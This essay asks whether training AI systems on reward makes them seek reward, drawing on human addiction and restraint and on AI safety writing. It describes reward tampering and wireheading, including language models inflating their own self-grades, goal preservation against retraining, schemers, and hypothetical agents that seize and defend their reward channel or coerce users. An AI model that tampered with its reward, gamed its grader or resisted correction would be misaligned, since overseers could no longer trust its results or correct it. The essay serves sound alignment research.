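# Human Addiction and Restraint as Evidence About Reward-Seeking in AI

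## Reward, learning and wireheading in brains and machines

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that scores its actions. Its uses include training the language models behind chatbots. A long-running dispute in AI safety is over what such systems end up valuing. A system might come to value the reward itself, and perhaps interfere with whatever delivers it, or it might come to value the things its designers meant the reward to encourage. Humans are the usual test case because the brain also appears to learn from a reward signal, and drugs let people push that signal up directly. Most people who could take such drugs do not, and some who take them become addicted. Writers on AI safety cite both facts, usually to support opposite conclusions.

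### A robot that bins rubbish

A robot that collects rubbish in an office might run a program that issues 10 points whenever a sensor in the bin detects a piece of rubbish. The points are the *reward*, a number that the learning process uses to make some behaviour more likely. The *reward channel* is the physical route by which reward reaches the learner. In this robot, it consists of the sensor, the code that turns the sensor's reading into points and the memory cell that stores the result.

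The robot's *policy* is its learned mapping from situations to actions (if a can is on the floor ahead, close the gripper; if the gripper is full, roll to the bin). At first the policy is close to random. The robot bumps into desks and grips air until it happens to drop a can in the bin and receives ten points. The learning program must then decide which earlier actions the reward should strengthen, a problem called *credit assignment*. Gripping and dropping the can helped, but the robot also took a detour round a potted plant that did not. A crude program that strengthens every recent action will strengthen the detour a little too. The difference between useful and irrelevant actions shows only over many trips. Reward cannot directly strengthen an action the robot has never tried.

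Learning from the bin sensor alone is slow, so many programs also keep a *value function*, a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is, and update it from experienced reward. Holding a can beside the bin earns no points, but points usually follow, so the estimate for that situation rises, and then so does the estimate for holding a can on the far side of the room. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) explains for non-specialists the standard formulation, in which the value of a situation is the sum of present and expected rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, ten points three steps away are worth 7.29 now. The estimate can be wrong. If somebody unplugs the bin sensor, the robot will keep rating the bin highly until enough unrewarded trips lower the estimate.

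Learners also differ in what they store. *Model-free learning* records which actions led to reward. *Model-based learning* builds a model of how the office works (cans roll, the kitchen door shuts at six) and uses it to plan. If the cleaner moves the bin overnight, a model-free robot keeps driving to the old corner until repeated failures weaken the habit. A model-based robot that has seen the bin in its new place can plan a new route immediately.

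In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a model-based agent that predicts the world and its own rewards, then takes the actions that score best on those predictions. The agent cannot query the real reward function about hypothetical actions, so it learns about reward only by observing the rewards that actually occur. When the robot compares two plans, it therefore ranks them by its own learned estimate of reward, and a plan to rewire the bin sensor may score high or low. Byrnes concludes that an agent built this way is generally trying to do something, but generally not trying to maximise the reward signal.

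### The brain's counterpart

Byrnes hypothesizes that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply a person's reward, while the cortex learns its model of the world from scratch during a lifetime. This hypothesis concerns the brain's overall design and goes beyond settled neuroscience. Each genetically specified source of reward, such as hunger, warmth, sex or social approval, is an *innate drive*. How rewarding a thought or plan is depends on the state of the body. The thought of a salty cracker is more rewarding when the body is short of salt, and the prospect of a large meal makes a plan more rewarding before dinner and less rewarding after it.

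The best-studied part of the system is dopamine, a chemical messenger released by a small population of midbrain neurons. Many neuroscientists think it carries a *prediction error*, the reward received minus the reward expected. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague provided the founding evidence in 1997. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques fired more at an unexpected reward, or at a cue that announced one. These neurons fired less when an expected reward did not come, and did not react when a fully expected reward arrived on schedule.

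A short rule turns such errors into learning:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the current estimate, r is the reward just received, α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the bracket is the prediction error. Suppose the robot's estimate for dropping a can in the bin is 4, the actual reward is 10, and α is 0.1. The error is 6, so the estimate rises by 0.6 to 4.6. As V approaches 10, the error shrinks towards zero and learning stops. Temporal-difference learning, a version that handles sequences, replaces r with r plus the discounted value of the next situation, which is how value spreads backwards from the bin to the far side of the room. Neuroscientists still use the simple rule. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, a 2026 study of monkeys, fitted it to the animals' rewards trial by trial to compare the resulting errors with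 measured dopamine.

Under this rule, a learner learns nothing new from a reward it already predicts. Leon Kamin found this in rats in the 1960s. Once a first cue fully predicted an outcome, the rats learned nothing about a second cue that he presented alongside it, an effect known as blocking. Much later, Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons in a similar experiment, and the rats did learn about the second cue. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters caused the learning by producing the dopamine signal.

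Some findings conflict with the prediction-error hypothesis. Dopamine neurons vary by region, and many do not behave like error signals. In one region, dopamine climbs steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, contrary to the simple theory, though a modified version can account for this. Costa, Shimbo, Stalnaker and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, report that dopamine also supports learning about events that carry no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the present framework to be either much improved or abandoned.

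How much of this does the comparison with machines need? Rather little, I would say, is the honest answer a neuroscientist might give.

Wireheading needs an internal signal that strengthens whatever led to it, and some outside means of raising that signal. Experiments in which animals stimulate their own brains support both points, whatever dopamine encodes. In *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, Schultz (2024) reviews many of these experiments, in which monkeys and rodents repeat the lever presses and choices that excite their dopamine neurons, but he notes that nobody has run this test on people.

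Reward in this sense differs from pleasure. The robot's ten points involve no feeling. In people, reward and pleasure are only loosely related. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, stresses that brief bursts of dopamine teach an animal about stimuli and actions rather than simply registering how pleasant something is. A hedonist pursues a feeling, which is therefore not quite the same as pursuing reward. Someone who pursued reward would want the signal to fire whether or not it felt like anything, and hardly anyone describes their ambitions that way.

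### Wireheading, and how near drugs come to it

*Wireheading* means obtaining reward by acting directly on the reward channel instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. The robot would be wireheading if it wrote a large number into the memory cell that holds its points. This is the most direct form of *reward tampering*, which covers any change to the process that computes or delivers reward, such as bending the bin sensor so that every can counts twice. If the robot instead tips out the bin and puts the same can back fifty times, researchers call it *specification gaming*, because the sensor and code work as built but the designer failed to foresee the trick.

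The idea of wireheading goes back to *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954), which found that rats would work for a current delivered through a wire into certain parts of the brain. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's own account. In it, a rat that had gone a day without food stopped at the spot in a maze where it received the current and never went on to the food. Another rat, given a lever that switched on the current, pressed it about once every five seconds.

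The word "wirehead" came later, from science fiction. People usually credit Larry Niven's stories about characters addicted to electrical stimulation of the brain, but the first use is uncertain. In the message-board thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, one contributor looked through Niven's 1969 story and found only "current addiction".

Byrnes distinguishes between a weak wireheading drive, where an agent wants more reward all else being equal, and a strong one, where it wants only reward. He suspects that almost everyone has the weak drive, if wanting to feel good counts as wanting reward, but that almost nobody has the strong one.

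Addictive drugs are the closest most people come to the rat's lever. They raise dopamine chemically, whether or not anything good has happened, and Schultz points out that the surge mimics the chemical effects of a positive prediction error. Under the update rule, the error from an ordinary reward shrinks toward zero as the estimate catches up with the reward. But if a drug forced an error of at least 5 on every dose, however high the estimate already was, then with α at 0.1 the estimate would rise by at least half a point per dose and never level off. Dudhabhate and Costa mention a similar theory of addiction, in which prediction errors grow without bound, but caution that researchers still debate whether it is true.

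Drugs still fall short of a wire into the reward channel, partly because they act on only part of the reward system. Schultz lists reward signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, some of which may motivate behaviour without any prediction error, and a person who has taken a drug can still be hungry, cold or ashamed. Overwriting the robot's single number, however, replaces all of its reward. A drug's effect also fades with tolerance, so users seek larger doses, whereas electrical stimulation does not seem to wear off in the same way. Schultz connects this escalation to the ordinary rule that expectations rise until the same dose no longer exceeds them. That is hard to reconcile with the theory of unbounded errors, in which the prediction error produced by the drug never goes away, so at least one of the two accounts must be incomplete.

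Heroin is a weaker temptation than access to its own reward channel would be for a machine. This difference affects the analogy in both directions, because people who refuse heroin have resisted only the weaker temptation, while people who become addicted have given in even to that.

### Two inferences from the same facts

In a short 2013 note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard discusses a 2011 result by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent increase the reward it observes. Their reinforcement-learning agents choose to use it, which Hibbard regards as a precise analogue of a rat stimulating its own brain through a wire. He says he does not become a methamphetamine addict himself because he values his health and his wife, and he can foresee that addiction would make him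 stop valuing them. He infers that agents can avoid wireheading if their goals refer to a model of the world instead of a reward signal.

Neither Ring and Orseau's result nor Hibbard's explanation of his own abstinence settles what training produces. Ring and Orseau define their agents as pursuing observed reward, so their result leaves open whether a learning process would create such an agent. Hibbard's explanation is one man's introspection, but the human case is interesting because his brain presumably learned from reward too.

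The hopeful inference is that learning from reward does not by itself make a creature value reward, because people learn from reward all their lives, know that certain drugs would supply a great deal of it, and mostly leave those drugs alone. A trained agent need not value reward either, and may instead value something like clean floors. The opposing inference starts from people who become addicted. If someone with many drives and years of other attachments can come to organise their life around a drug that imitates the brain's learning signal, then an agent trained on a single number may come to pursue that number once it finds a way to control it directly. It may also plan to gain that control without ever having experienced the result.

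## What counts as seeking reward

An agent that "pursues the number" might want the number for its own sake, want it for what it brings, or merely repeat actions that used to raise it. People who argue from addiction and abstinence often conflate these claims, but evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

### The choice test

The plainest definition comes from *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by AI safety researcher Alex Turner on how reinforcement learning affects the systems it trains. A *reward-seeker*, which Turner calls a "reward optimizer", is an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward.

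An experimenter could use two doors to run this test on the rubbish robot. One door leads to a can beside a bin with an unplugged sensor, so the robot earns nothing for binning the can. The other leads to a button that gives ten points, with no rubbish to pick up. A reward-seeker chooses the button, both in this office and in offices it has never seen.

The robot must know what each door leads to. If it still expects points from the unplugged bin, it might pass up the button even if it cares only about points. The experimenter must also switch learning off, because a few accidental presses could otherwise train the robot to prefer the button and so create the trait the test is meant to detect.

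Turner notes that an agent can pass without explicitly representing reward and without any inner process that searches for it. If every button in the training offices was red, a robot with the crude rule "press red things" would pass until somebody painted a button green. The word "reliably" is therefore important, because a crude rule is less likely to work in a wide variety of situations.

Researchers who study language models often define reward-seeking by what goes on inside the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (whatever scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* (2026), a post that uses a toy mathematical model to ask when training produces such reasoning, has a similar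 working definition. It also points out that a model could earn high reward with no concept of reward, in the extreme case by memorising a table of good actions for every training environment.

These definitions can classify the same system differently. The robot with the red-button rule passes Turner's test, at least for a while, but has no representation of a grader. A model that constantly thinks about its grader might still choose doing the task over satisfying the grader if the two conflicted.

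### An end, a means or a habit

A *terminal* reward-seeker wants reward for its own sake, while an *instrumental* one wants it for some further purpose. For example, a robot that cares only about mapping the building may bin cans diligently because it expects that low scores would lead its designers to retrain it into something that no longer cares about maps. This is *goal preservation*, which means acting to keep one's current goals from being changed, because one would then stop pursuing them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* counts both kinds as reward-seeking, because under oversight both make a model's behaviour follow its beliefs about what earns reward. The two should behave differently once training ends for good. The robot would then leave the cans and go to map the building, whereas a terminal reward-seeker would still want the button.

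A third robot wants reward in neither way. Training strengthened its can-gripping because points followed, so reward explains how it came to grip cans, but the robot does not pursue reward. We cannot tell this from its training record alone, as an example from Turner shows. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, then training selects for reaching red things exactly as strongly as it selects for getting reward. Training may have selected all three robots for high reward, but it does not follow that any particular one wants it.

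### Tampering with the score and gaming it

Wireheading, reward tampering and specification gaming are kinds of action, and an agent could perform any of them from any of these motives. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, draw the line by the route an action takes to the score. A task-focused action affects what the grader observes only by changing the world:

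O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′)

In the equation, a is the action, s′ is the resulting state of the world, and o is the observation that determines the reward. The equation means that once s′ is known, a gives no further information about o. Dropping a can in the bin satisfies it, because the sensor responds to the can. Tipping the can out and binning it again also satisfies it, which is why that trick is specification gaming. Bending the sensor violates the equation, because the reading changes while the contents of the bin do not. Africa and Ting call every action that violates it wireheading, a broader use of the word that covers reward tampering in general.

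They also prove that if a tampering action is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while task-focused actions earn at most r on average, then tampering earns at least 1 − r more on average than any task-focused action. If r is 0.8, the advantage is at least 0.2. The proof concerns the best possible policy for the reward as implemented. It does not show whether training would produce that policy.

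In their experiment, training did produce wireheading as they define it. They had two small language models answer questions and then grade their own answers, with the grade serving as the reward. When one of the models wrote one-sentence news summaries, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. This is poor evidence that the model wanted reward, because high grades earned reward and training made them more common, much as it made can-gripping more common in the robot.

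The popular term "reward hacking" adds to the confusion because it covers two behaviors. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward function during training, as when a boat in a video game learned to circle for power-ups instead of racing, from cheating on a task set in words. A model can cheat on such a task even when no reward exists anywhere in the process. The post argues that the two behaviors are nearly the same only in a model that seeks reward, because such a model treats training itself as a task to cheat on.

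### Planning, and what the agent takes as fixed

*Physics of RL* distinguishes between taking actions that lead to high reward and thinking about the grading process, then optimising for that. Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that this combined two separate questions: whether the agent plans ahead, and whether it treats the reward process as part of the world it can alter. He imagined someone who wants to be healthier and builds a powerful agent whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The agent is meant to suggest exercise routines and cheer the user on. In his account, combining the possible answers to the two questions gives four ways it could go wrong.

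| | Reward process open to change | Reward process taken as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans ahead** | Behaves well until it can seize its own reward signal, then sets it as high as possible and defends it | Behaves well until nobody can stop it, then forces the user to exercise for ever |
| **Does not plan ahead** | Happens to raise its reward signal directly, and reinforcement turns the accident into a settled habit | Happens to game the health measurements slightly, then more and more, until it is threatening the user |

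Olds's rat belongs at the lower left because it found the current without planning to. The feared AI that plots to capture a reward channel it has never accessed belongs at the upper left, and a rat pressing a lever is weak evidence for that fear.

Hibbard is harder to place. He avoids methamphetamine because he foresees what it would do to his values. He plans ahead and knows that his reward process can change, but he uses this knowledge to keep that process as it is. An agent in the upper-left cell must also want a higher reward signal.

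### The wider family of fitness-seekers

An agent can be organised entirely around its training without wanting reward. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a group broader than reward-seekers: AIs that seek to be selected by training and deployment, or seek something that leads almost directly to selection. "Fitness" here refers to this kind of selection, not to genetic fitness.

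The familiar member of the group wants high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another cares about each action separately and wants the *return* on it, the discounted sum of rewards from that point onward:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If three successive actions bring rewards of 2, 0 and 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, their returns are 10.1, 9 and 10. An agent that seeks a high return for each action separately could therefore face different trade-offs at each step. Language models are usually trained with a single reward at the end and the same return for every action, which makes this agent indistinguishable from one that seeks reward over the whole episode.

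An *influence-seeker* wants to be the system that does the work after deployment, and would give up reward to stay in that position. The choice test would miss it. Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training inside a sealed container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that wants reward on the episode should accept, provided it believes the offer. An influence-seeker should decline, because accepting might keep it from being deployed.

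The group excludes fixed habits, such as hard-coding the expected answer to a faulty test, and schemers, which want to be selected as a means to some further goal. Redwood suggests that training might turn a schemer into a fitness-seeker, because the part of its reasoning that determines when to stop chasing reward is never used during training and could weaken. There seems to be no human parallel to test this on, since an influence-seeking person would have to care above all that their present habits stayed in control of their brain.

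It can even be unclear which number counts as the reward. An AI could raise the figure in its log files without changing the reward that the training update uses, and Redwood Research treats wanting one as a different motive from wanting the other.

### Five cases

Someone who eats pizza for its taste may look like a reward-seeker. In a footnote, Turner imagines a choice between pizza without pleasure and pleasure without pizza, and expects most people to choose the pleasure unless they badly need the calories. He concludes that people are usually weakly motivated by experience. But he doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's prediction errors, and a single choice about food is hardly a reliable pattern. The same person might refuse the warm feeling of a friend's visit if it came without the friend. Eating pizza for its taste also involves no tampering, since the taste buds are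 working normally.

Whatever the user's motive, taking heroin comes close to wireheading because it acts on part of the reward channel. One user may take the drug for the rush and choose it over nearly everything else. Another may take it as a means of stopping the pain of withdrawal, and a third may inject out of a habit he openly hates. Only the user who keeps choosing the rush resembles a terminal reward-seeker, and even that user may want the feeling more than the reward signal.

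We can't apply the choice test to a gambler until we decide what the reward is. If it is the money, we could offer the jackpot without the game or the game without the jackpot. A gambler who wants to be rich would take the jackpot. One who would put the money straight back into the machine apparently wants to play, though both might lose the same amount on an ordinary evening. The gambler leaves the brain's reward process intact, though the casino may be exploiting a weakness in it.

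A model that edits the tests that grade it is tampering with reward if the test results feed into its training. If a customer is using the model outside training, the same edit is cheating on a task. The edit alone does not show whether the model is seeking reward, trying to show the customer a pass, or repeating a habit from earlier training.

A model that considers what the grader rewards meets one part of Apollo Research's definition, because it represents the grader. It might do this because the grader's standards are a good guide to what the user needs, as a student might consult a mark scheme to learn what a good essay looks like. Apollo Research tries to distinguish this motive from reward-seeking by making a model believe that the grader rewards something that conflicts with what the developer intended. A model that then follows the grader meets the definition in full, though its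 motive may still be unclear. Redwood Research describes a difficult case in which an AI sincerely sees itself as a helpful assistant but has learned in training to believe that users want whatever earns reward. It would act much like a reward-seeker, but might behave better if someone persuaded it that the user wanted something else.

### Does everyone maximise reward in the moment?

Some people reject these distinctions because they think everybody maximises reward in the moment. On this view, someone who turns down heroin must have found refusing more rewarding than accepting. The abstainer and the addict are then both reward-seekers with different tastes.

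Suppose Anna refuses the drug on Monday and takes it on Tuesday. A defender of the claim will say that refusing was more rewarding on Monday and taking it was more rewarding on Tuesday. If she had done the reverse, the defender would swap the explanations. If her choice is the only evidence of how rewarding each option was, nothing she does can count against the claim, and nobody could have used it to predict her choices. The claim also doesn't distinguish people who take drugs from people who avoid them, which is the difference that made the human case interesting.

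The claim becomes testable once someone measures reward independently of choice. *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, an economics research project, suggests one possible method, which uses a brain-scan signal from the ventral striatum that tracks prediction errors. Because those errors depend on what the person expected, the signal carries information about the expectation. If Anna refused the drug even though such a measure showed that she expected more reward from taking it, that would be evidence against the claim.

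Such a measure would concern expected reward, though, so a more plausible version of the claim is that perhaps people always take the option their brains value most. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx points to evidence that human minds have something like a value function, simple representations of expected value that steer behaviour. The claim could be true of Anna without making her a reward-seeker, because the plan her brain values most may be to stay sober for her daughter's birthday. Likewise, the plan the robot rates highest can be to bin a can, even when it knows that the sensor is unplugged.

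## The argument from people who do not wirehead

A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Many researchers conclude that a capable enough trained system will try to maximise that signal. Turner believed this himself while writing a doctorate on the subject, and he reports hearing Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, argue much the same at a workshop. In *Reward is not the optimization target* he replies that training a system on reward does not generally make it want reward, and people are one of his main examples. He does not set the argument out formally, but the part that concerns people comes to this:

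1. People learn by reinforcement, at least in the ways that matter for the comparison.
2. People mostly do not pursue reward as such. They care about things like dogs and friends.
3. So reinforcement learning does not by itself produce reward-seekers.

The argument's weaker conclusion is that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seekers, and a single creature that learned by reinforcement and does not seek reward would prove it. A stronger conclusion is that reward-seeking is unusual among such learners. Humans are much weaker evidence for this, because they all share one brain design and so amount to roughly one case. Turner argues for something close to the stronger claim. He predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above all else.

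He concedes that some people value reward for its own sake, and he calls those who value it strongly the best remaining evidence that a trained agent might do the same. He expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some degree, but less than they care about other things.

### What reward strengthens

The prediction is based on an account of how reward changes a learner. Turner imagines someone going for pizza with friends after work. She thinks that seeing them will be fun, that the shop is close and, at the till, that she should take out her wallet. The first bite triggers reward in her brain, and credit assignment makes the thoughts that led to it more likely next time. Because those thoughts were about friends, streets and food, not reward, she becomes a little fonder of evenings out but no keener on reward itself.

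If she had been thinking about how strongly the pizza would activate her reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and she would have become slightly more inclined to act for reward. Turner considers this the most direct route to wireheading, in which an agent already acts for reward and training strengthens the habit. Even this agent would need to think about where the shop was, and reward would strengthen those thoughts as well.

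Suppose a person trains the rubbish robot by pressing a button whenever it bins a can, and the robot works out what the button does. Turner asks why the robot would want to press the button itself. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has made it want that. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot might still want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change its values. That would be goal preservation, which could be dangerous, rather than reward-seeking.

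One objection is that reward accompanies every success, so a robot might associate cans with reward early on and start acting on that association. Turner replies that, by the same logic, a robot that always works in a blue room could come to bin cans in order to make the wall blue. Nobody expects this, so he sees no reason to expect it of reward. The parallel is imperfect because the wall is blue whatever the robot does, while the reward comes only when it bins a can. A learner that tracks the effects of its actions therefore has a reason to notice the reward but not the wall.

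A language model also differs from the robot because it has been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner (2025), in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, accepts that thoughts about reward could therefore be present from the start, and that training could strengthen them.

### A correction and a restriction

Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how GPT-3, an early language model, began to use the meanings of words instead of just statistical associations between them if training can only strengthen thoughts that a system already has. Turner conceded that his wording had been imprecise or wrong for reasons like this one. In November 2022 he revised the essay, writing instead that reward makes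 certain actions more likely in certain situations and reshapes the network as it does so.

A toy calculation shows what was wrong with the original wording. Let the robot's policy have two inputs, x₁ for a can in view and x₂ for a blue wall in view, each equal to 1 when the thing is there. The probability that it closes its gripper is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

Set w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0, so that the wall has no influence on the decision. With both in view, p is 0.73. The robot grips the can and receives a reward R. A *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the policy directly so that rewarded actions become more likely, then changes each weight by

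Δwᵢ = α × R × (1 − p) × xᵢ

If α is 0.1 and R is 10, both weights rise by 0.27. The wall played no part in the decision, yet the robot is now more inclined to grip when it sees one. If the robot had an input representing "this will earn points", and that input had been active at the time, its weight would have risen by the same amount. The robot has no such input, so there is no weight to raise, and that part of the original claim holds for this small network. But in a deep network, training also changes what the inner layers represent, so it could in principle create a representation of reward that was not there before.

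Turner doubts that it usually would. If an agent earns reward by turning right at the exit of a maze, its policy has to distinguish exits from walls, so training will build whatever the policy needs to do that. He sees no similar pressure on the policy to represent the reward itself, which is a number in a computer's memory. This argument is convincing as long as finding the exit and earning the reward always coincide.

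In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. People often plan with a model of the world, which puts them outside that class. Turner also writes that he has considered a few model-based designs and thinks the main lessons carry over, although the design will affect which values grow. The human example can support his claim about PPO only if those lessons do carry over.

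We also cannot infer how a trained system works from the name of its training method. A network with memory, trained by a model-free method on two levers whose rewards sometimes swap, can learn to switch levers after a run of failures, and can do so even after its weights stop changing. The model-free method has then produced a system that keeps track of where the reward is.

### A drug on the other side of the world

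Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement-learning algorithms, under stated conditions, end up with the best possible policy for their reward. If those proofs applied to people, Turner points out, a person's own learning algorithm could force him to become a drug addict. His example is *value iteration*, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours:

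V(s) ← max over a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is the discount factor.

Turner gives no figures, but suppose that a drug fifty steps away brings a reward of 100 and that γ is 0.99. The first sweep through the table raises the value of the state next to the drug, each later sweep raises the value of the state one step further back, and after about fifty sweeps the value of the learner's current state rises too. From that state, the drug is worth 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60. If the only alternative is a nearby meal worth 10, the learner sets off for the drug, and it would do the same from up to 229 steps away. A less patient learner, with γ at 0.95, would value the drug at only 7.7 and eat the meal.

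By contrast, a learner that relies on its own experience eats the meal if it has never reached the drug. Its table still holds the starting value for the drug state, say zero, and no number of sweeps will turn that zero into 60. Wandering at random would hardly help, because if every step offers two directions and only one leads towards the drug, the chance of fifty correct steps in a row is about one in a quadrillion.

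The proofs avoid this by assuming, in effect, that the learner tries everything. Turner replies that an agent that tried every action even once would soon kill itself, so a general agent in the real world will not explore that way and need not try wireheading either.

This seems right as an answer to the proofs, but it does not fully explain human restraint, because most people who have never tried heroin still know roughly what it does. A planner can put a high value on a place it has only heard about, and some people do travel abroad because drugs are easier to get there. Ignorance therefore cannot explain why everyone else stays at home. Something must lower or override the value they assign to the drug, and one candidate is foresight, which Hibbard credits for his own abstinence.

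### Whether people are reinforcement learners

Christiano's main objection to the human example was that people do not appear to be pure reinforcement learners, and he thought most psychologists and cognitive scientists would agree. Evolution selected human minds for fitness, and he would find it surprising if the best design turned out to be only reinforcement learning on a built-in reward. The details of people's desire for their children's success and their fear of death seemed to him to fit poorly with the theory that all desires come from such learning. People cannot learn to fear death from their own deaths, though they might learn something from near misses and the deaths of others.

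If processes other than reward shape what people want, those processes may be why people care so little about reward. People would then be weak evidence about a system whose goals come mostly from reward.

Byrnes answered that he did not know what "pure" meant. The code for a model-based agent includes a part that learns to predict the world without any reward, as well as parts that estimate value, compute the reward, set up the network, and move data between memory locations. He would still call it a reinforcement-learning agent. He thinks the brain is similar. For instance, its circuit for regulating heart rate must come from the genome, because an animal that had to learn the skill would die before it did. He was sure that the psychologist Steven Pinker would object to this view.

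He may be right about the label, but Christiano's point does not depend on it. Christiano restated the point without the label, saying that brains do many things besides search for policies that earn high reward, and that those things seem to have a massive effect on which goals people end up pursuing. He found it more plausible that reinforcement learning is one influence among several, but that theory is too weak to support Turner's inference.

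Byrnes made some concessions. He thinks the brain's reward function has an outsized influence on people's goals but is not the only influence. If he had written the essay, he would have limited it to a class of model-based algorithms that includes human learning, and claimed only that such an agent will not *necessarily* try to maximise reward. This is the weak reading of the conclusion, and the evidence from humans supports it fairly well. It would fail only if the brain's additional machinery is what stops people from seeking reward and an ordinary model-based agent has nothing like it.

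Christiano objected that a claim that left out the algorithms developers actually use would have far fewer implications for AI safety. Turner's 2023 restriction to policy-gradient methods, which developers do use, addresses this objection. But Byrnes had narrowed the claim in the opposite direction, to the kind of learner that people are. Human behaviour therefore best supports a different claim from the one that matters most for machines trained with PPO.

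### Where the task and the reward come apart

Christiano's other reply is about training rather than people. He argued that a policy of choosing whatever seems likely to earn reward will tend to score higher than a policy of trying to do the task. Training selects for high scores, so he usually expects it to find reward-directed policies over time.

Suppose the robot's bin sensor misses clear plastic bottles, which make up a tenth of the rubbish. The robot can bin 60 items an hour, earning ten points for each one the sensor registers, and the office has more rubbish than it can handle. A robot whose goal is clean floors picks up whatever is nearest, so 54 items register and it earns 540 points. If its goal is points instead, it skips the clear bottles and earns 600. With a perfect sensor, both robots would earn 600 and training on the scores would not favor either. Christiano thinks a perfect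 reward signal would take extraordinary effort to provide, so he expects some gap in practice.

A third possibility is that the robot could keep its attachment to clean floors and also learn to ignore clear bottles. It would then earn 600 points without wanting points. A robot that wants points has an advantage over this one only when it meets a flaw it has not already learned to exploit, so the pressure towards reward-seeking should grow with the number and variety of flaws in training. Christiano himself allowed that a complicated mixture of rules of thumb might be faster or simpler than explicitly pursuing reward.

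Turner objected that a higher score may be a reason why training *should* produce a reward-seeker, but it does not explain how training *would* produce one. If the robot never tries leaving a bottle on the floor, the extra sixty points cannot affect it. Byrnes added that many training methods also penalise some kinds of network, and such a penalty might favour the policy that scores slightly lower. It may also matter that the robot sees cans and bottles while it works but never sees its points.

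Christiano still regarded the difference in scores as a strong reason, though he agreed that nobody has a theorem. Olli Järviniemi reviewed Turner's essay favourably, then withdrew his endorsement and later restored it. He ended up between Turner and Christiano, holding that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning guarantees that a trained system will care about reward, but that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

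The human case makes Christiano's two replies depend on each other. What people care about often differs from what their brains reward, as it does when someone is on a diet. If this kind of gap reliably turned reinforcement learners into reward-seekers, and if people were simply reinforcement learners, most adults would be reward-seekers by now, but they do not seem to be. Christiano can keep his prediction about machines only if other mechanisms in the human brain, or something else peculiar to people, explain why it fails for them.

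### How far restraint should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to state what is at stake in these differences. Let N be the view that reward-seeking is not the default result of reinforcement learning, and D the view that it is. Let E be the observation that most people do not wirehead or do the nearest thing available to them. Then

P(N | E) / P(D | E) = [P(N) / P(D)] × [P(E | N) / P(E | D)]

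The last bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the evidence favours N over D. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities.

Suppose that restraint has a probability of 0.9 if N is true and 0.1 if D is true. The ratio is 9 to 1, so someone who began undecided should end up 90 per cent confident in N. But people may have special features that would make them restrained even if reward-seeking were the default for learners in general. If those features raise the probability of restraint under D from 0.1 to 0.6, the ratio drops to 1.5 to 1, and the same person should be only 60 per cent confident in N, even though the observed behaviour is the same.

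| | P(E given N) | P(E given D) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in N, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No special features** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 69% |
| **Special features likely** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 27% |

The evidence can weaken this much even if we are not sure that the special features exist. Suppose restraint under D has probability 0.9 if people have such features and 0.1 if they do not. A 62.5 per cent chance that people have them is then enough to make the overall probability of restraint under D 0.6, because 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6.

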